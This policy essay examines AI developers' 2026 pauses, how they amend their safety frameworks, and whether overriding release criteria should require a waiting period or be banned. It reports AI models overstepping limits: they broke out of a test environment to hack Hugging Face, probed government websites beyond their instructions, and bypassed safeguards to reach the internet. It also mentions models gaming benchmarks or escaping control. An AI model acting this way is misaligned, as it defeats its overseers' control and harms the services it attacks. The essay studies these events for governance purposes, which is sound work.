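In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used the time to strengthen research environments and extend monitoring. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

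OpenAI was also worried about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. So a rule written in advance called for this delay, unlike most of the other delays.

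It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the rule. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other tasks waited until engineers had moved them to safer systems. That might count as a halt followed by a quick restart, or as a slowdown where the rule required a halt. The answer depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its safeguards, which the company judges itself. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical.

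The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. In one case, agents found keys for retrieving Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives a different trigger, an internal model that bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, so the company itself judged when the pause could end.

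On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

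OpenAI delayed the launch because the model fell short, which is the reverse of an override. But Jain did not explain what the bar was, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. The company also had a reason to look careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. However, OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, and a company that cared only about publicity would have wanted a new model to show there.

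OpenAI had also delayed an earlier release, in July 2025, to run more safety tests on a model that anyone would be able to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI published it on 5 August. Earlier that year, the company had released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users, and reversed it within days. Some testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, but trials with users looked good and the company went ahead. A waiting period suited the downloadable model, which could not be recalled, while a withdrawal window was possible for the ChatGPT update, although withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already done.

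The August changes included a standing rule for stopping work. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. The rule therefore favours pausing when staff are in doubt, but the model keeps running until someone acts. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

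In September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should also have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This rule would set no minimum delay, so a team that had prepared its documents early would not have to wait.

### Anthropic's postponements

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei announced the delay in an essay on 30 November and stressed that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He said that the delay had freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to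 put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That number does not show how many of the issues were serious.

Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei explained, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that the company's misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company also limited its own staff's use of another model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Limiting internal use matters because employees may give a model access to code and computers that a customer could never reach.

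Like OpenAI's pauses, these delays mainly gave people time to get work done. The managers had identified a weakness and wanted to fix it before launching; they were not waiting to see whether they still wanted to launch. The delays therefore provide little evidence about whether a compulsory wait would change the minds of managers determined to go ahead.

They do show that developers sometimes delay a launch despite pressure to go ahead. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month, and the price had fallen below the initial $83 the week before the essay appeared. The shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, but this is only weak evidence that investors accepted the delay, since they may have been reacting to something else.

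Amodei also hopes that other companies will follow. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a developer shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to adopt them. Bryan and colleagues do not count arrangements meant to influence other people as self-binding, so by their standard a delay meant partly to set an example is only partly self-binding. Such a delay can still make a model safer, but the company may stop delaying if nobody follows.

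### A fixed wait for new models

In the same essay, Amodei announced the 14-day deployment lag. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait that long before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is narrow, since researchers can still use older models and test the new one during the wait. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and a company in a hurry might be tempted to describe a new model as a modest update.

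A short gap between generations is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from running too fast for people to follow. In this process, AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei said that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could soon be able to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The gap's purpose doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic being in a hot state or reconsidering.

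Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long, as the kind of speed limit he wants in law. *The Straits Times*, which carried the Reuters report, describes the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Another possible explanation is that a company waiting alone loses ground to its competitors, whereas a law would delay them all. Someone could therefore sincerely want 90 days for everyone but accept only 14 for their own company.

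Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company describes the wait as an experiment, so it could presumably shorten or abandon it too.

| Delay in 2026 | What the company held back | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The company resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, from August | Work on Astra outside the safer systems | Each task must meet the new security requirements |
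| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own safety bar |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, and longer if progress on safety is too slow |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

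Only the last row describes a delay that is mandatory regardless of what managers think of a particular model. That delay covers research use, not decisions to override release criteria.

### Who can change a framework

A developer that wants to launch a model despite an unmet criterion can make an exception or rewrite the criterion. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can do both, because the *Preparedness Framework* lets them make all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises them, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by prolonging its review.

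The safety committee of OpenAI's board can examine decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the company's framework doesn't require a launch to wait for the board's review. In 2025, while restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's thresholds. The committee can therefore block a release if it acts in time, but it isn't guaranteed any time to deliberate.

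Changes to the framework itself follow the same route. The advisory group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. A fast track exists for urgent new risks: the group processes a report quickly, and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. This resembles the British gambling rule that lets customers tighten a limit at once, but the framework lacks that rule's compulsory wait before loosening a limit.

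OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. A High model, one level below Critical, significantly increases existing dangers. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

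The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's caution protects people less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But the clause lets OpenAI loosen its rules just when a competitor's launch has put it under the most pressure. It also ties the minimum to the least careful developer. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a rival at three, the last condition would let OpenAI fall to four, and only its own judgment of the overall risk would keep it higher. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly but does not say that it must do so beforehand.

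Anthropic's former rules gave more people a say. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic also promised to publish a new version before it took effect, but the policy set no minimum notice period, so a change could take effect an hour after publication. That version, too, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

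In February 2026 Anthropic amended its own rules to remove its most demanding promise, which was to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Anthropic argued in the new version that if one developer paused while others with weak protections carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

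Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model, even though it had dropped its promise to pause. In that promise, Anthropic had specified in advance a situation in which it would stop, while the November delay depended on what its managers thought best that month. Amodei now wants legislation to pace all developers, and according to Johnson he suggests that a federal agency could decide when a pause is warranted. This partly supports Seip's remark that people in politics try only to bind others, although the legislation would also bind Amodei's own company.

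Google DeepMind is vaguer about amendments. Under the framework it published in February 2025, Google's internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with. It warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Like the OpenAI and Anthropic rules described here, the framework set no minimum time between deciding on a change and applying it. Holders of Compound's tokens, by contrast, must wait at least two days to change the settings of a lending service.

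Companies have changed their rules shortly before a launch. OpenAI published the current version of the *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 and released a major model, o3, the next day. The new version added the clause on rivals and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. There is little sign that the old rules would have blocked o3, since OpenAI had rated earlier models only "medium" for persuasion and the old version allowed it to release models with that rating.

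Anthropic's case is more troubling. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed a security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle its models. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. The change may have been a reasonable correction to a standard that no company could meet, or it may have been an override, in which a developer loosens a criterion so that it counts as met. Outsiders could not tell which, and they had little time to ask before the launch.

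### What the law requires

Two sets of public rules now cover changes to these frameworks, and neither requires advance notice. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. If they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

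These rules set deadlines for reporting a change but don't require a delay before making one. A developer in California could loosen a criterion on the 1st of a month, launch a model on the 2nd and explain the change on the 30th. Under the European rule, officials would learn of the change sooner, but still possibly after the launch.

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law lets the developer change the framework first, so a company in a hurry has a legal reason to loosen a rule openly instead of ignoring it. This is an improvement because the public at least learns about the change. A required wait before the new version took effect would prevent the company from acting on the looser rule immediately, but the law does not include one.

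The legal document may also leave out a company's strongest promises. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both sets of rules. This document is separate from the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework describes a top tier of hacking ability in nearly the same words as the Critical threshold, but omits the instruction to halt further development. If OpenAI removed that instruction from the *Preparedness Framework*, it is doubtful that the duty to publish a justification would apply. Anthropic also has a separate document for complying with the California law.

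OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the governance framework. The company presents material changes to the safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes a list of changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of the update. The document does not require either body to approve a change before it takes effect.

An outside review could impose a wait more directly. In August 2026 the Trump administration briefed selected companies on a process for evaluating models before release, but Axios reported that nobody yet knew how long a review would take. A review with a minimum length would work as a waiting period the developer could not waive.

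### Whether launch pressure has shortened testing

A rule on overrides matters most if commercial pressure changes how companies test their models. The best-documented early case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. *The Washington Post* reported that the safety team had about a week to test the model, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

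In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3 before its planned launch. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competition, and one who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A week-long test would have missed those abilities unless testing methods had become much faster.

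OpenAI replied that they had, because it had automated many of its tests. The *Preparedness Framework*, published a few days later, partly supports this. It explains that OpenAI was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so fewer days need not mean less testing. But some of the deeper studies it mentions, such as laboratory work in biology, cannot go much faster even with more computing power. The same passage shows that OpenAI was fitting its tests to its release schedule.

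Outside groups have continued to get short testing periods, with seven or eight days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The developers' own staff may have tested the models for much longer. Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". Evaluators with this access could start well before a launch date, which would make the last week less important.

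The evidence that pressure is the cause comes mostly from unnamed employees and testers. They know more than outsiders, but the unhappy ones are the most likely to talk to reporters. Companies have the opposite bias, since they announce postponed launches but have no reason to announce rushed ones. Better evidence would come from comparing the testing schedule a company set before training with the tests it had finished by launch day, and recording who agreed to drop the rest. Developers could publish this without revealing how their models work, and it would show how often launch dates cut testing short.

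## Whether AI developers should wait before an override or be forbidden one

Neither the leading developers' frameworks nor the laws that cover them set a minimum wait before an override. Most parts of such a rule could come from existing delays, such as the confirmation step in British gambling and the timelocks in lending software.

### A delay rule in five steps

1. When a test shows that a model does not meet a release criterion, staff record the result and the date. From then on, the company may use the model only for safety testing.
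2. A manager who wants to go ahead anyway writes a request that names the exact version of the model and gives reasons. It goes to the company's board and to an outside auditor on the same day.
3. Thirty days pass, counted from the day the auditor confirms that the request is complete.
4. The board takes a fresh vote. If it does not vote, the request lapses and the model stays on hold.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can let the company use the model early for one stated purpose. A separate panel reviews every such exception within two weeks and can cancel it.

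Loosening a criterion so that a model meets it counts as an override and requires the same steps as any other. A tighter criterion takes effect at once, as a lower deposit limit does for British gamblers.

The hold in step 1 covers the company's own staff as well as its customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model is dangerous if someone might steal it. A wait does not prevent theft, since the model exists throughout the 30 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that delaying only the public release widens the gap between what a company can use and what everybody else can see. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026 and the public still did not have four months later. Delaying only the public release would also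 give managers little reason to reconsider, because they lose less by waiting to sell a model they can already use for their own research.

Thirty days is roughly how long one round of outside testing takes. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the EU's code of practice lists at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation. Testing time is a firmer basis for the length of the wait than launch pressure, because nobody knows how long launch pressure lasts.

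### One case under three rules

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 12 March. One of its release criteria is that the model must refuse at least 99% of 1,000 test requests for help with making a dangerous virus. In the results on 2 March, the model refused 978 (97.8%) and answered 22. The next day a rival launches a new model. The head of product argues that 15 of the 22 answers contain only information found in a biology textbook, and that the model would score 99.3% if the graders counted those as passes.

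If the company has free discretion, the chief executive hears this argument on 3 March, finds it convincing and approves the launch. If the head of product is right, the company loses nothing. If not, the public gets a model that gives dangerous answers more often than the company thought acceptable when it wrote the criterion.

Under the delay rule, the head of product files a request on 3 March and the board votes on 2 April, three weeks after the planned launch. Meanwhile, the auditor asks two virologists to read the 22 answers. If they agree that 15 are harmless, the board has a good reason to approve the launch. If they find only four harmless, the score is 98.2% and the board will probably refuse. But it can still approve, and if the directors want the launch as badly in April as they did in March, the public gets the same faulty model three weeks later than planned.

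If overrides are banned, the model stays on hold until it passes the test. If the test was sound, this is the right result, whatever the board wants. If the test was faulty, engineers have to train the model to refuse textbook questions too before it can pass. This might take until mid-May, and it would make the model less useful to biology students without making it safer.

| | Free discretion | 30-day delay | Ban on overrides |
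|---|---|---|---|
| Launch if the test was faulty | 12 March | 2 April | Mid-May, after needless retraining |
| Launch if the test was sound | 12 March, with the danger unfixed | After a fix, unless the board insists on 2 April | After a fix |
| Who examines the excuse | The chief executive | The board and the auditor | Nobody, since no excuse counts |
| What the rule relies on | Good judgment on the day | Something changing within 30 days | Sound criteria, and a company that keeps the ban |

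Two virologists could read 22 answers in a day or two, so most of the benefit here comes from the outside check and little from the passing of time. But if the company required the check without a fixed wait, each day the virologists took would delay the launch by a day, and managers would have a reason to hurry them or choose quicker ones. A fixed wait removes that reason, because rushing the check would not bring the launch forward.

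### Four claims behind the delay

A delay is a good rule if managers make worse decisions under launch pressure, the pressure eases during the wait, some overrides are justified, and a flexible rule is less likely to be scrapped than a strict one. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

The experiments with unfair offers and the coats ordered on cold days show that people choose differently in a hot state, and managers are unlikely to be immune. The press reports about GPT-4o and o3 fit this, though they are evidence of shorter testing, not of worse judgment. Commercial incentives could also explain hasty launches. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a race to the bottom spurred by such incentives, and people can respond to them calmly. A manager who owns shares in the company may see the danger clearly and still conclude that launching pays, because the company gets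 the revenue while other people suffer most of the harm. Waiting a month would not change those incentives. To deal with a conflict of interest, a company has to give some of the decision to people who don't share the interest, so there is reason to involve the auditor however long the wait is.

The claim that the pressure eases in time is the most doubtful of the four. Some launch pressure is tied to an event, such as a developer conference, an investor meeting or a rival's launch, and a 30-day wait will usually outlast it. The pressure of being behind in a race is not, and a company three months behind its rival may well be just as far behind 30 days later. Parliaments are the closest comparison, and their record is mixed. British MPs reversed their vote on assisted dying after 15 months, but the Commons stood by all ten bills that came back to it under the Parliament Acts. Those waits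 also lasted more than a year.

The claim that some overrides are justified has better support. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Criteria that rest on such measurements will sometimes fail a model that should pass. They will also sometimes pass a model that should fail, as may happen when a model has learned to game a benchmark, and managers in a hurry won't file a request to correct that error. Poor measurement is therefore as much a reason to add criteria as to override them.

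The clearest example of how flexible rules might last longer is Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and then postponed a model in November without being required to. An older post, *Proposal*, suggested that AI developers commit in advance to pausing if a model argued for its own improvement. It judged that developers would not agree to an indefinite halt because they would lose too much. One abandoned promise and one opinion are weak evidence. A flexible rule can also survive because it no longer stops anything. The US House of Representatives has kept its 72-hour rule partly by setting it aside whenever a majority wants to act sooner.

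Taken together, these points favour a delay more as a way to get outside information than as a way to let managers cool off.

### The case for a ban

The best reason to forbid overrides is the size of the possible harm. In the numerical comparison of rules above, once each mistake caused a loss of 100 units, a delay had to stop 28 of 30 mistakes to beat a ban, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a month's wait would stop so many. The researcher Katja Grace makes a similar point about AI development as a whole in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She also thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI development would fail to restart it for a very long time, because they would not forget about something so valuable. Similarly, a company with a faulty criterion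 loses some months of sales and has every reason to find the fault, while an engineered virus cannot be recalled.

Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, because the benefits of powerful AI are great and authoritarian states must not build it first. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) calls it a blunder to stop AI progress and resume later from a worse position. These objections are weaker against a ban on overrides, which stops only models that fail their developer's own criteria and leaves everyone free to build others. But a company could still end up in the position Leicht describes if it held back a model because of a faulty test and lost customers to a less careful rival.

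A ban also commits a company before it knows how well its safety methods will work, though this may do less harm than one would expect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. In the model, fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive the safety research will be does little harm, unless that research also makes models more capable. A small error in a release criterion can do more harm than one in a budget share, however, because it can block a whole model rather than waste a little computing power.

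Rivals can also rely on a ban more than on a delay, because a delay affects when a company may release an unsafe model but doesn't settle whether it will. Suppose a second company will hold back its own unsafe model only if it is at least 80% sure that the first company will do the same. If the first company's board approves four in ten override requests after the wait, the second company can be only 60% sure when it learns of a request, so it launches. A breach of a ban is also easier to spot, since any release with an unmet criterion breaks the rule. To spot a breach of a delay, outsiders would have to know when the waiting period began.

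Finally, developers can't wait out a ban, so the quickest legitimate way to launch is to meet the criterion. Under a mandatory delay, a manager who files an override request on 3 March can spend the month booking advertisements and promising the model to customers for 2 April, so refusing costs more by the time the board votes. Italy similarly used the League of Nations' delay to ship an army to Ethiopia's border.

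If overrides are forbidden, a developer can also get a pass illegitimately, by pressuring the people who grade the tests. In the invented case, the head of product could ask the graders to take another look at those 15 answers, and no request would reach the board. A ban therefore needs an outside auditor as much as a delay does. It also needs protection against repeal, as Anthropic's abandoned promise shows.

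### Deployment lags, the nearest proposals

Researchers and executives debated mandatory waits intensely in late 2026, but they proposed deployment lags, not delays before overrides. A lag is meant mainly as a speed limit and applies to every new frontier model, even one that meets all its criteria, whereas a delay before overrides would apply only when a model fell short. The two rules still share many design problems, and researchers have estimated the effects of lags.

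*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed design. During training, a developer regularly saves versions of its model, called checkpoints. Under Wang's rule, it would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from its exact contents. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

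A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, pointed out that it is hard to say when a model's training has ended. A wait counted from that moment is therefore easy to dispute. The fingerprint addresses this problem because anyone can check the date it was filed. Wang would let the developer keep training during the wait, since a ban on training would give it a reason to hand over fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would pay a penalty.

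The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to wait perhaps nine months after a model's training ends before using it for AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They argue that this would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. The wait was one of four options. The others were a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a ceiling on risk that outside assessors would enforce. Amodei's proposed legal wait is much shorter, at 60 to 90 days, though a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

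The estimates of how far such rules would slow AI progress are modest:

| Rule | Estimated delay | What it delays | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day lag | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day lag | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day lag | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day lag | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
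| 60- to 90-day lag | About 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | The "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, a 60-day wait sets them back five or six days. This loss recurs with each new model, which is presumably why the total delay is longer than a single wait.

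Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the 60- to 90-day wait but would make it longer. His estimates are the midpoints of wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His results are similar to Gould and Bostock's, but both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. Häggström uses simpler arithmetic to argue that Anthropic's 14-day wait is also too short. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

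Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable, which is about two-thirds in their illustration. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has longer-term benefits, so they would ideally combine the two but would settle for whichever had the better political chances.

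Continued research on the previous model weakens a speed limit but helps an override delay, because the developer loses less by waiting. A company that has to hold back a failing model for 30 days can keep using and selling the one that passed. If a 60-day lag on every model delays superintelligence by about four months, an occasional 30-day hold should delay it much less. The estimates do not include lost sales, which may matter more to a manager with a launch date.

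Two other proposals would tie internal use to public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to spend 90 days in public use before it could help build its successor. He argues that if a company's monitors cannot stop a customer from building a bioweapon, the company should not trust them to oversee the model's work on the next generation. Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research, with no fixed wait. Neither rule could apply directly to an override, since the public should not be testing a model that has failed its criteria. But a board could borrow their reasoning and ask any manager who wants an exception for internal use only why the model would be safe enough for the company's own servers if it isn't safe enough to sell.

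### Objections to a delay

If the race never lets up, the pressure will be the same after the delay, so waiting will be useful only if people do something with the time. The rule should therefore assign them work. For example, it could give the auditor 20 days to publish a report on the request and require the company to answer it before the vote. The request has to be complete before the delay begins because, in the experiments by Imas and his co-authors, waiting helped only people who already knew their options. The reader who noted how hard it is to tell when training has ended also warned that a long lag would let new abilities build up without any feedback from real use. Outside testers could supply some of that feedback during an override delay, without a public release.

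Rivals will gain customers while a company waits. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States as a whole has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI improves, he argues, computing power will increasingly determine the speed of progress, because more of it allows more AI researchers to work in parallel. He also considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power while American companies could not, or export controls breaking down. But his argument is about countries, and no American developer has a nine-to-one advantage over its main American rival, so a company that waits alone could fall well behind.

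A law that bound every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, but the company with the strictest criteria would still wait most often, because the wait applies only to companies that miss their own criteria. Its managers would learn to write looser criteria. The remedy is to set minimum criteria for all developers and apply the delay to at least those.

Staff could also try to start the clock early by filing a request for every model in case it fails. The rule in step 2 makes this harder, because the request must name one exact version and give reasons for overriding a result that already exists. If the company then changes the model, the clock should normally restart. FTC staff applied this principle to merger review in 2009, when a lawyer asked what would happen if a takeover target went bankrupt during the waiting period. The staff replied that the companies could amend their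 filings and begin a new 15-day wait that day. They added that companies already 15 days into their wait would have no reason to amend. If every safety fix restarted the clock, engineers might likewise leave a fault alone until after the vote. The auditor should therefore be able to accept a fix without restarting the clock if it only makes the model safer.

A company might also launch just before a test it expects the model to fail, the way investors rush to sell before a trading halt. To prevent this, the rule has to treat a missing result as an unmet criterion.

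Exceptions tend to grow, and the attack on Beanstalk shows what can happen when the people who benefit from an emergency power can also invoke it. Under Wang's narrow version, the auditor, not the company, could release one named checkpoint early to deal with one incident, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage and that a newly trained model could counter. A public body would then confirm or revoke the permission. A rival's launch would not count as an emergency. Publishing the number of exceptions each year would show whether they were becoming routine.

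The most serious objection is that the company can repeal the rule. It could copy Compound's timelock, so that any change to the delay has to wait out the delay first. That would stop a chief executive from abolishing the rule on the morning of a launch, but not one who plans a month ahead. A company's board can also ignore its own procedure, which Compound's software cannot do. The auditor's position is just as weak. According to comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit was about to hold up its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry that a bank cannot withdraw.

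Penalties for misleading the auditor would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish audited figures on their use of computing power in documents that carry penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. They expect executives would then check the figures much more carefully. Override requests could go into the same reports. Courts could also hold a company responsible for the results of an override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with AI legislation, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. Under the delay rule, a plaintiff would have a dated document showing that the directors knew a criterion was unmet. That would make directors more careful, but it would also give managers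 a reason to keep failures off the record, so the auditor needs to see the test results directly.

### Bans for the gravest criteria and delays for the rest

A company could use both rules, forbidding overrides where a mistake might kill many people or could not be undone and requiring a delay for all others. Ontario regulates doorstep sales this way, banning them for furnaces and giving buyers ten days to cancel most other contracts. The ban on overrides might cover criteria on help with biological weapons, the ability to escape human control, and any serious danger in a model that people can download. The delay would cover faults that a company can correct after launch, such as the flattery in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI reversed within days.

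The banned list has to be short and its criteria specific. Lifland and his co-authors propose a more ambitious version, a ceiling on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. They consider this ideal but admit that it would be hard to run well because assessing risk is so subjective. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model's risk was above 1%, though they are much less likely to disagree about whether it refused 990 requests out of 1,000.

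The virus test in the invented case would belong on the banned list, so a faulty test would again hold up a harmless model until mid-May. The company could reduce this problem for later models by letting the auditor approve corrections to a test that apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. Nobody could then use a correction to get the current model launched, and managers would have to argue for it before they knew which model it would help. The Riksdag did something similar when its members agreed on emergency powers before they knew who would govern in the next crisis. The current model would still have to wait or be retrained, but a two-month delay is acceptable for a criterion about deadly viruses.

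Managers could also get around the rule in a new way, by moving a criterion from the banned list to the other list and then asking for an override. If both steps took 30 days, the ban would amount to a 60-day delay. Moving a criterion off the banned list should therefore take much longer than an override, perhaps a year, and the change should not apply to any model that already exists. Adding a criterion to the banned list could take effect the same day.

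For some criteria, it will be hard to choose between a delay and a ban. A company can withdraw a model from its own computers within minutes, but it cannot undo a break-in that the model has already helped a customer commit. A mixed rule could follow the two levels of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework, with a ban on overrides at the Critical level and a delay at the High level. People would then dispute which level a model had reached, and the company should not be the only one to decide that.
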